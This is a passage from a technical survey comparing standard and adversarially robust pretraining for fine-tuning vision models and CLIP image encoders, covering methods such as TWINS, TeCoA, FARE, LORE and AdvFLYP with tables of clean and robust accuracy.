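The matched comparisons don't show that standard weights hurt on small datasets, although one might expect them to help only when there is enough data to retrain them. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained a ResNet-50 from all three sets of starting weights on three fairly small datasets, for 60 epochs at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

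| Dataset | Training images | Random | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | about 27,500 | 49.0% / 31.8% | 64.7% / 39.9% | 75.9% / 48.4% |
| Stanford Dogs | 12,000 | 7.3% / 3.6% | 42.0% / 13.3% | 60.1% / 19.8% |
| CUB | 5,994 | 12.4% / 3.7% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 65.7% / 26.6% |

Standard weights beat random ones on all three datasets. The gain was largest on CUB, the smallest of the three, where robust accuracy rose by 16 points. This is compatible with the failures on Aircraft that Ngnawé and colleagues reported, because their standard backbones did badly compared with robust backbones and with ordinary fine-tuning, not with random weights. Models that started from random weights barely learned Dogs or CUB, so they would probably have failed on Aircraft too, which is even smaller.

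Transformers seem to need pretraining even on CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 images. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained ViT-B at 8/255 for 40 epochs. Starting from random weights, the model underfit, with robust accuracy of only about 30% on its training images. Starting from standard ImageNet weights raised robust accuracy on test images by about 20 points under PGD and by about 16 on average under AutoAttack. Forty epochs may be too few for a random start, but the ViT-B that Yan and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, probably from random weights, reached only 31.0%.

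Starting from standard pretrained weights doesn't guarantee success, however. Without gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's size at each update, the pretrained ViT-B's gradients exploded at the very beginning of training, and it ended at 10% on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of random guessing. With clipping, it reached 48.3% under AutoAttack. Swin-B hardly needed clipping but was sensitive to the optimizer. With AdamW and a learning rate that dropped in steps, it also ended at 10%. AdamW with a cyclic learning rate gave 45.2%, and SGD with the stepped one gave 46.9%.

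Weakening the attack early in training also helped. Mo and colleagues removed the perturbation from random patches and blocked some of the attack's gradients during the first epochs, then phased both measures out. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the accuracy of ConViT-B, a transformer that begins with a convolution-like bias, rose from 34.2% to 49.3%. Swin-B, which had already trained well, gained only 0.6 points. Gains from the ε schedule of Ngnawé and colleagues were similarly uneven, and were large mainly in runs that would otherwise have failed.

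Pretraining can help without any extra images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pretrained most of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 itself, without labels, on puzzles such as telling how far an image had been rotated or putting shuffled pieces back in order. Adversarial training then reached 50.4% to 51.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 47.2% from random weights. It reached its best epoch after 45 to 60 epochs instead of 99. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore comes from an easier start to optimization.

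Using more data for standard pretraining made little difference in these experiments. In tests by Singh and colleagues, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, changed robust accuracy on ImageNet by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. In tests by Mo and colleagues, it made CIFAR-10 results slightly worse. Yet the best backbones in the benchmark by Heuillet and colleagues were all pretrained on more than the usual ImageNet collection. One possible reason is that the benchmark's datasets are small. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have enough images for a model to learn their classes, but a model fine-tuned on a few thousand images of aircraft or flowers may depend more on pretraining.

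### What a robust start adds

Starting from robust weights produced a large gain in an early experiment. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially pretrained a wide residual network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32, then adversarially fine-tuned it for five epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255. Compared with training from scratch, robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Removing 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only 1.0 point, so the gain didn't depend much on having seen similar objects.

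The CIFAR-10 comparison probably overstates the benefit of pretraining, though. The from-scratch figures, 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust, are identical to those Mądry and colleagues published. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that such networks reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, which is typical of robust overfitting. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues later reached 57.7% robust accuracy from scratch, about the same as the pretrained network, although the networks and attacks may not match exactly. Most of the remaining benefit of pretraining on CIFAR-10 is faster training on the new task.

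Hendrycks and colleagues add that pretraining without an attack gave no substantial robustness, which seems to conflict with the gains from standard weights on the same dataset. They probably trained too little to make a standard backbone robust, using five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Mo and colleagues trained theirs for 40 epochs and started at a rate of 0.1.

Hua and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of standard and robust backbones. They used six fine-tuning methods and did all training and testing at 8/255. The table shows ViT-B's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. The CLIP backbone was pretrained on about two billion image–caption pairs without adversarial examples, and the other two were pretrained on ImageNet.

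| Method | CIFAR-10: standard | CLIP | Robust | Caltech256: standard | CLIP | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5% | 45.3% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 5.3% | 36.7% |
| Adapters | 29.1% | 28.5% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 46.5% |
| LoRA | 47.7% | 41.0% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 45.2% |
| Bias only | 31.2% | 32.1% | 52.9% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 47.2% |
| Visual prompts | 31.4% | 24.9% | 54.3% | 9.9% | 4.9% | 46.8% |
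| Linear probing | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

Adversarial linear probing failed on every standard backbone. The best of them, Swin-B, reached 1.6%, while the robust backbones reached 36% to 54%. CLIP's far larger pretraining set didn't help. Its backbone did worse than the standard ImageNet one in nine of the twelve cases, and it never passed 7% on Caltech256.

With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the robust ViT-B led the standard one by only 1.2 points, while the gap for Swin-B was 7.3 points. On the smaller Caltech256, the gaps were 10.8 points for ViT-B and 14.4 for Swin-B. These figures understate the value of robust weights because full fine-tuning is often a poor choice for a robust backbone. When each set of starting weights is paired with its best method, the robust ViT-B leads by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.3 on Caltech256.

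Chen and colleagues found no advantage for robust weights on CIFAR-10. Averaged over three puzzles, full adversarial fine-tuning reached 50.8% from standard pretraining and 50.4% from robust pretraining. This difference is too small to be meaningful, since they list one of the robust runs as 49.6% in one table and 48.8% in another. They conclude that adversarial fine-tuning supplies most of the robustness and that robust pretraining mainly saves time, but standard pretraining saved about as much time.

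### Inherited and acquired robustness

Hua and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a network's final robustness comes from its backbone. They fine-tuned robust backbones twice, once without an attack and once with adversarial training. They counted whatever robust accuracy survived ordinary fine-tuning as inherited, and the rest as acquired:

$$R_{\text{adversarial}} = \underbrace{R_{\text{ordinary}}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{adversarial}} - R_{\text{ordinary}})}_{\text{acquired}}$$

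These are the results for the robust Swin-B on Caltech256.

| Method | Inherited | Acquired | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2% | 49.0 | 49.1% |
| Adapters | 3.9% | 48.8 | 52.7% |
| LoRA | 1.5% | 48.8 | 50.3% |
| Bias only | 0.8% | 51.6 | 52.4% |
| Visual prompts | 11.5% | 41.6 | 53.1% |
| Linear probing | 47.1% | 7.4 | 54.5% |

By this measure, a linearly probed model inherits about 86% of its final robustness from the starting weights, while a fully fine-tuned model inherits almost none. Chen and colleagues found the same loss of robustness on CIFAR-10, where a robust backbone had 0% robust accuracy after ordinary full fine-tuning.

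However, the split understates how much robust pretraining helps full fine-tuning, attributing almost nothing to it. Adversarial fine-tuning of a standard Swin-B reached only 34.8%, 14.4 points lower than starting from robust weights. The robust weights clearly helped, even though ordinary fine-tuning would have wiped out their robustness. They may make robustness easier to keep or relearn during adversarial fine-tuning, and measuring what survives ordinary fine-tuning can't detect this effect.

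Inherited robustness also weakens beyond the perturbation size used in pretraining. The robust backbones were adversarially trained at 4/255. On Dogs, linear probing had the best AutoAttack accuracy of the six methods at 4/255, with 73.5%, but at 8/255 its accuracy fell to 30.9% and it ranked fifth.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked ordinary fine-tuning step by step across 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods, all starting from a standard ViT-B, with attacks of only 1/255. On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates with four of the methods, including full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near update 400, then fell to about 10%. It fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters than with full or bias-only fine-tuning.

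A standard backbone has little robustness to lose, and part of the early rise reflects the network learning the classes. The fall is more informative, because robust accuracy more than halved while clean accuracy stayed high. Stopping training early would preserve some robustness, but 25% robust accuracy at 1/255 is little evidence of protection at 4/255 or 8/255.

Li and colleagues motivate their study with a linear model that has d weakly informative features, each with variance 1. Pretraining gives each feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires each feature to have a mean of at least 2.33/√(k+d) in the direction of the correct class. Fine-tuning more weights would then let the classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features.

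The calculation wrongly treats a feature's old and new contributions as independent noise, when both come from the same feature. The corrected requirement is 2.33√(d+3k)/(d+k), which is never below the pretrained model's 2.33/√d. When k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which can't change any prediction. The error doesn't affect the measured loss of robustness, but the theoretical model doesn't explain that loss.

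### Keeping more of the pretraining

Because linear probing preserves robust features well, Hua and colleagues used it first, training the head adversarially on a frozen robust backbone before full or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Starting from this trained head instead of a random one raised robust accuracy by 2.44 points and clean accuracy by 3.88, averaged over four methods and five datasets.

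The gains varied widely across methods and datasets. Full fine-tuning gained 6.2 points of robust accuracy on average, while the other three methods gained between 0.5 and 2.2. With full fine-tuning, Dogs gained 20.8 points, Caltech256 gained 6.3 and the other datasets gained less than 2. Dogs is a special case because its images come from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned many of the breeds and may have seen some of the test images. After full fine-tuning, the Dogs network had the same clean accuracy (91.55%) and AutoAttack accuracy as the linear probe it started from. Apparently the second stage changed almost nothing, and the gain came from preserving a backbone that already suited the task.

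Starting full fine-tuning from a trained head can improve robust accuracy even if the head was trained without an attack. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning reached 49.1% robust accuracy from a random head, 52.9% from a head trained without an attack, and 55.4% from an adversarially trained one, so training the head without an attack gave more than half of the total gain. On CIFAR-10, the total gain was under two points, and most of it required adversarial training of the head.

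Ordinary linear probing can also help predict, with little compute, whether adversarial linear probing will beat full fine-tuning. Across 51 models on five datasets, linear probing's relative advantage over full fine-tuning without an attack correlated at 0.90 with its relative advantage under attack. This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests because Hua and colleagues paired every linear probe with every fully fine-tuned network on a dataset, so each run appears in several data points.

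TWINS preserves a different part of the pretraining, the feature statistics stored in a ResNet's batch normalization layers. These layers rescale each internal feature using its mean and spread. TWINS runs two copies of the network that share all weights outside those layers. One copy uses the mean and spread of the current batch, and the other keeps the values from robust pretraining. Each copy sees half the batch, so training takes little more computation than usual. Across five datasets, TWINS improved on classic adversarial training by an average of 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points in accuracy under AutoAttack.

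Liu, Xu and colleagues also provide some evidence on robust overfitting during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a robust ResNet-50 with classic adversarial training, robust accuracy after 60 epochs was 0.5 to 2.9 points below its peak, with the largest drops on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. TWINS reduced the largest drop to 0.8 points. Rice and colleagues saw a drop of about 8 points when training from scratch on CIFAR-10, but over 200 epochs. Robust overfitting therefore occurs, at least mildly, when fine-tuning a robust backbone, and longer runs might make it worse.

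### Is robust pretraining indispensable?

Liu, Xu and colleagues call robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness", and Hua and colleagues also call it necessary. Work from 2025 and 2026 that used schedules and more careful tuning has weakened that claim. The next table compares standard and robust starts across cases that differ in budget, task and the number of weights trained.

| Weights trained and task | Backbone | Budget | Robust accuracy, standard start | Robust accuracy, robust start | Source |
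|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, Caltech256 | Swin-B | 8/255 | 0.6% | 54.5% | Hua and colleagues |
| LoRA, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 8/255 | 47.7% | 56.3% | Hua and colleagues |
| All, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 8/255 | 50.5% | 51.6% | Hua and colleagues |
| All, CUB | ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 19.7% | 26.6% | Liu, Xu and colleagues |
| All, Aircraft, fixed ε | Swin-B | 4/255 | 4.8% | 56.5% | Ngnawé and colleagues |
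| All, Aircraft, scheduled ε | Swin-B | 4/255 | 32.0% | 49.9% | Ngnawé and colleagues |

The claim holds for frozen backbones. A linear probe on a standard backbone has essentially no robustness at 8/255, and there is no evidence so far that longer training would change this. The claim also generally holds for parameter-efficient methods on small datasets such as Caltech256, but LoRA on CIFAR-10 is an exception.

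The claim is wrong for full fine-tuning with plenty of data. Chen and colleagues' experiments and the ViT-B result both show standard weights nearly matching or equaling robust ones on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An easy task can have the same effect as a large dataset, as Ngnawé and colleagues found with a standard ConvNeXt on Imagenette.

The two sides disagree most on small datasets with many similar classes. With gradual budgets, standard backbones learned the task on Aircraft, but their robust accuracy stayed well below that of robust backbones. A standard backbone is therefore enough here for someone who mainly needs clean accuracy and some robustness, but a robust one, if it exists, is the better choice when the goal is the highest robust accuracy.

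The training recipe may explain part of the failure with fixed budgets. In *TWINS*, the standard ResNet-50 trained with a fixed budget of 8/255 reached 19.7% robust accuracy on CUB, 13.3% on Dogs and 39.9% on Caltech256. The four supervised backbones of Ngnawé and colleagues averaged 16.0%, 7.8% and 32.6% on the same datasets with a scheduled budget, and less on all three with a fixed one. The two studies used different data splits and attacks, and the networks trained with a scheduled budget had higher clean accuracy than the ResNet-50. But the recipes also differed. *TWINS* used SGD and kept the learning rate at its full value for 30 epochs, while Ngnawé and colleagues used AdamW and a rate that fell from early on. Another reason to suspect the recipe is that the Swin-B collapsed or trained well depending on its optimizer and learning-rate schedule.

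In the benchmark by Heuillet and colleagues, matched standard and robust backbones won equally often after 50 epochs, which contradicts the claim more strongly. But the benchmark's scores combine results on clean, corrupted and attacked images, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that robust pretraining isn't necessary for good overall performance when there is time to tune and update the whole network. The Aircraft results are better evidence about robust accuracy because they report it separately.

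A backbone may not need much adversarial pretraining to be useful. Liu, Xu and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s with four different perturbation budgets, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. AutoAttack accuracy was 24.8% after pretraining at 1/255, 25.8% at 2/255, 23.5% at 4/255 and 27.7% at 8/255. Pretraining at 1/255 gave slightly more robustness than the usual 4/255, although clean accuracy was four points lower. If this holds on harder tasks, the important difference is between backbones with no adversarial pretraining and those with even a little, so labeling both 1/255 and 8/255 backbones "robust" loses less information than one might expect.

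## Experiments on CLIP image encoders

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web to produce similar lists of features, called embeddings, for each image and its caption. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", one per class, and picks the class whose phrase is closest.

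This works for any class someone can describe, with no further training. Accuracy on such tasks is called zero-shot accuracy, and much of CLIP's usefulness depends on it. Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images, also rely on CLIP's encoder. But the encoder has no robustness of its own. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large CLIP model averaged 73.1% zero-shot accuracy on clean images from 13 datasets and 0.0% under attack at 2/255.

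Researchers therefore fine-tune the image encoder adversarially on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and test it on others. The goal is to make the encoder robust without losing the general features CLIP already had. A classifier trained from scratch has no pretrained features to lose. The earlier experiments that fine-tuned CLIP backbones on small classification tasks measured performance only on the new task.

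### TeCoA: the usual loss with a text-based head

The first method, TeCoA, comes from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It turns the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into phrases and computes their embeddings once with the frozen text encoder. For each training image, PGD finds a perturbation that makes the correct phrase a poor match, and the image encoder then learns to match it anyway:

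$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{\exp(s_y(x+\delta)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k(x+\delta)/\tau)}$$

Here s_k is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the phrase for class k, y is the correct class, and τ is a constant kept from CLIP's pretraining. This is standard adversarial training with a fixed head made of text embeddings. Mao and colleagues report that their approach raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

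They used two-step PGD at 1/255 and trained for ten epochs with SGD. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports that Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results from the same loss with ten-step PGD, two epochs and AdamW.

### FARE: matching the original embeddings

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two weaknesses in TeCoA. The loss involves only ImageNet's class phrases, so training can distort how images relate to all other text. It also ignores the length of an embedding, which vision-language models use. Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original image encoder and trains the new encoder φ to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original gave the clean one:

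$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

A low loss also keeps clean embeddings close to the original ones, because δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that a small shift in an image's embedding changes its similarity to any text only slightly, even for classes absent from ImageNet.

Both methods fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs, using about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain it. The tests used the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The zero-shot figures are averages over 13 datasets.

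| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, the classification loss was clearly better. TeCoA trained at 2/255 beat the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images, but it lost 13 points of clean zero-shot accuracy, about twice as much as FARE. The drop varied widely between datasets. On Stanford Cars, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA at 4/255 but only to 63.8% with FARE. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, it fell from 62.6% to 22.5% with TeCoA and to 18.3% with FARE.

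FARE's advantage is in clean accuracy, not robustness. Its half-point lead in zero-shot robust accuracy at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset on which it scored 50%, no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both methods score about 31%.

### LORE: limiting drift on clean images

In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found that clean accuracy was unstable early in fine-tuning with FARE's loss and fell substantially, especially at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 10/255.

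This helps narrow down why adversarial fine-tuning can go wrong at the start. Ngnawé and colleagues observed delays while networks were learning new classes with an untrained head. FARE has no head and no new classes, and its encoder's outputs on clean images are exactly right when training begins. Strong perturbations can therefore damage good pretrained features even when there is no new task to learn. This fits Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that a sudden increase in the perturbation budget made the network lose a task it had already learned.

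LORE keeps FARE's loss but limits how far each clean embedding may move:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The constant ρ sets the limit on clean drift. During training, a small extra network assigns each image a weight for a penalty on this drift. Training raises the weight where the drift exceeds the limit and lowers it where the drift is below it. A penalty with one fixed weight gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

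The limit guarantees that an image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2√ρ. With ρ = 0.1, one of the values used, this maximum is 0.63, which is too large to guarantee that predictions stay the same. The evidence for LORE is therefore mainly experimental. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy over 13 datasets for a ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder, with the same budget in training and testing.

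| Budget | Clean: FARE | Clean: LORE | Robust: FARE | Robust: LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 18.2% | 22.5% |

The gain in clean accuracy grew with the budget, as we would expect if the constraint prevents damage from strong perturbations. The gain in robustness is more surprising, since a constraint can't improve the lowest adversarial loss an encoder could reach in principle. Khodabandeh and colleagues suggest that the constraint steers training away from poor solutions.

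LORE also helped outside CLIP, on DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on images alone. After fine-tuning on ImageNet at 8/255, the larger of two DINOv2 versions reached 80.5% clean and 21.8% robust accuracy with LORE, compared with 69.4% and 16.0% with FARE.

### AdvFLYP: repeating CLIP's pretraining under attack

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the data as well as the loss. Its method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes on a million captioned images from the web, in batches of 256. The attack perturbs all the images in a batch together so that they match their captions poorly. The image encoder then learns to match each perturbed image to its own caption rather than the other 255, as in CLIP's pretraining. The text encoder stays frozen.

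A fuller version adds two penalties, one on changes in predictions and one on changes in embeddings. Each compares the current encoder's result for the perturbed image with its result for the clean image and with the original encoder's result for the same perturbed image. The prediction penalty comes from PMG-AFT, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* because they thought direct adversarial training could make CLIP overfit.

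All the methods below trained a ViT-B/32 with two-step PGD at 1/255. The figures are averages over 14 zero-shot datasets, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Method | Training data | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | ImageNet images | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet labels | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet labels | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP | Web captions | 54.3% | 34.9% |
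| AdvFLYP with both penalties | Web captions | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The fuller version of AdvFLYP still outperformed TeCoA under stronger attacks, but both had little robustness left. At an attack budget of 4/255, four times the training budget, AdvFLYP had 4.0% accuracy and TeCoA had 2.5%.

FARE's low robust accuracy here probably reflects the training recipe. Khodabandeh and colleagues got 35.6% from FARE at the same budget on a similar set of datasets. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports nearly equal robust accuracy at 1/255 for FARE (38.7%) and TeCoA (38.4%).

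### Captions mattered more than the contrastive loss

Two further experiments by Xing and colleagues help separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. In the first, they used CLIP's contrastive loss on ImageNet with its ordinary class labels. Robust accuracy was 31.2%, a percentage point lower than with TeCoA, so copying the pretraining loss alone didn't help. However, the test put that loss at some disadvantage, because about 33 pairs of images share a class in a random batch of 256 ImageNet images, and the loss treats the two images' identical captions as wrong answers for each other.

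In the second experiment, a vision-language model generated a caption for every ImageNet image. Training on these captions with the contrastive loss and both penalties gave 36.9% robust accuracy. This was 3.0 points above PMG-AFT, which used class labels, and 0.8 points below the version trained on web data. Most of the gain over PMG-AFT therefore came without web data, once each image had its own caption, although Xing and colleagues stress the value of web data.

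Captions add less to methods that never used labels. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that caption supervision on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, raised zero-shot robustness over FARE by 1.2 points at 2/255 and 1.4 at 4/255, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues' method also combines captions with embedding matching. In Cui and colleagues' runs, it was half a point more robust than FARE at 2/255 but one point less accurate on clean images.

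Web data helped preserve CLIP's general abilities. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 images without adversarial attacks. With ImageNet images, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, but average zero-shot accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. With web images, both accuracies stayed almost unchanged. Some of the specialization seen with TeCoA therefore comes from ImageNet itself, not from adversarial training.

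### What remains of the from-scratch loss

These methods mostly add to the standard adversarial loss. PMG-AFT, for example, keeps TeCoA's cross-entropy on perturbed images and adds a penalty with two parts. The first compares predictions for clean and perturbed images and is similar to the penalty in TRADES. The second is new. It compares the model with the original encoder, which would make no sense in training from scratch. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, the two parts together raised TeCoA's robust accuracy by 1.7 points and its clean accuracy by 2.9.

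The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to predictions or embeddings. In AdvFLYP, the prediction penalty alone raised robust accuracy from 34.9% to 37.4% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The embedding penalty alone raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left robustness unchanged. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern at 2/255, where PMG-AFT was more robust than FARE (32.0% against 29.3%) but less accurate on clean images (54.1% against 57.1%).

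They explain that matching embeddings resists change equally in every direction, whereas matching predictions mainly resists changes that would affect the choice among the training classes. Their method, TRAG, combines a classification loss with a penalty on embedding changes that gives more weight to directions in which small changes to a text's input would move its embedding. It reached 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy, compared with 49.2% and 26.3% for TeCoA.

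That comparison may understate what the plain classification loss can do. In these runs, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, its own training set, from 61.9% to 55.7%, but it raised clean accuracy there in the runs by Schlarmann and colleagues at the same budget. The encoders differed in size, but a weak training recipe could also explain the drop. The evidence against using TeCoA's loss unchanged is strongest for clean zero-shot accuracy, where FARE beat TeCoA in the runs by Cui and colleagues, Xing and colleagues, and Schlarmann and colleagues. For someone who needs robustness only on the training dataset, the ImageNet results favor TeCoA over FARE.

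### Adversarial pretraining from scratch

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did not need to preserve old features because they trained CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images from the start. They combined CLIP's contrastive loss with a captioning loss and did not use an earlier encoder as a reference. Only the text encoder had ordinary pretraining, and it stayed frozen. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, was far more robust in zero-shot classification than the fine-tuned encoders. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over nine other datasets.

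| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine datasets, clean | Nine datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, 336×336 | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

The ImageNet result is more impressive because ΔCLIP, unlike TeCoA and FARE, was not trained on ImageNet. But ΔCLIP was less robust than FARE on EuroSAT, with 5.0% robust accuracy compared to 11.1%.

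But the comparison doesn't show that training from scratch is better than fine-tuning, because almost everything else differed too:

| | FARE and TeCoA | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14, which is larger |
| Final resolution | 224×224 | 336×336 |
| Perturbed images in training | about 2.6 million | about 5.8 billion |
| Source of those images | ImageNet | DataComp-1B, a web collection |
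| Largest training budget | 4/255 | 8/255 |

ΔCLIP trained on more than 2,000 times as many perturbed images as the fine-tuned encoders, although nearly 90% of them were only 112×112 pixels. Its training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The fine-tuned encoders had also benefited from CLIP's original pretraining, but that pretraining involved no attacks.

Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned encoders' weakness to overfitting to ImageNet. If they are right, the problem is the narrow data rather than the pretrained starting point, and fine-tuning on broader data could close some of the gap. Consistent with this, Xing and colleagues found that both clean and robust accuracy rose steadily as they added web images. A fair test would be to adversarially fine-tune a standard ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B, using as much adversarial training as ΔCLIP had.

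One further result does suggest that adversarial pretraining makes later adversarial training easier. Wang, Xie and colleagues also used perturbed images while training LLaVA to follow instructions. Training failed completely with the standard CLIP encoder, but it worked with ΔCLIP and raised accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, from 41.1% to 52.4% under attack at 8/255. Gradually increasing the perturbation budget might prevent the failure, since this let standard backbones learn the Aircraft dataset in experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues.

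## Explanations and theory

Researchers have proposed several reasons why adversarial fine-tuning can fail: clean and adversarial gradients conflict, a randomly initialized head damages good features, the network inherits fragile features from pretraining, or training involves too few weight updates or too few images. These explanations lead to different predictions, so existing experiments can rule some of them out for particular failures. For example, training longer should fix a shortage of updates, but a shortage of images should hurt even a network that fits its training set.

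### Opposed gradients

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned robust ResNets with a TRADES-type loss. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of its clean term and its penalty with respect to the backbone's weights. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Over 60 epochs, the average cosine stayed roughly between −0.55 and −0.3 on DTD, a dataset of textures, and between −0.5 and −0.2 on CIFAR-10. They argue that this conflict between the two terms makes training unstable and sensitive to its settings.

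One remedy, AutoLoRa, adds low-rank matrices to the backbone during training. Clean images pass through the backbone and these matrices, but the clean loss updates only the matrices and the head. The backbone learns only from perturbed images, partly by matching the predictions that the combined network makes for the clean versions. The matrices are not needed after training. AutoLoRa also sets the learning rate automatically and shifts weight from the clean loss to the adversarial loss as clean accuracy rises.

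AutoLoRa raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by an average of 1.8 points for ResNet-18 and 1.7 for ResNet-50 across six datasets, compared with ordinary TRADES-type fine-tuning. It was also less sensitive to the starting learning rate. With the automatic learning rate switched off, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 27.2% and 27.5% for three starting rates from 0.001 to 0.03, while the ordinary method's accuracy fell from 24.1% to 18.3% as the rate rose. Separating the two objectives therefore seems to help, but a negative cosine is weaker evidence of a fine-tuning problem than it appears, as a small example shows.

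### A linear illustration

In an illustrative example, which does not model a real network, a linear classifier has one strong feature with a mean of 0.5 in the direction of the correct class and a hundred weak features with a mean of 0.02 each. An attacker can shift every feature by ε = 0.03. The average clean margin is the weighted sum of the means, and the attack lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

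| Weights | Clean margin | Adversarial margin |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 weights at 1 | 0.5 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.5 | 2.5 − 101 × 0.03 = −0.53 |
| Strong feature at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47 |

Raising a weak weight by one unit adds 0.02 to the clean margin but changes the adversarial margin by 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01. Clean training therefore pushes each weak weight up, while adversarial training pushes it down. A network that starts near zero and trains adversarially never acquires the weak weights, but a network that starts from standard training already has them, so adversarial training must remove them.

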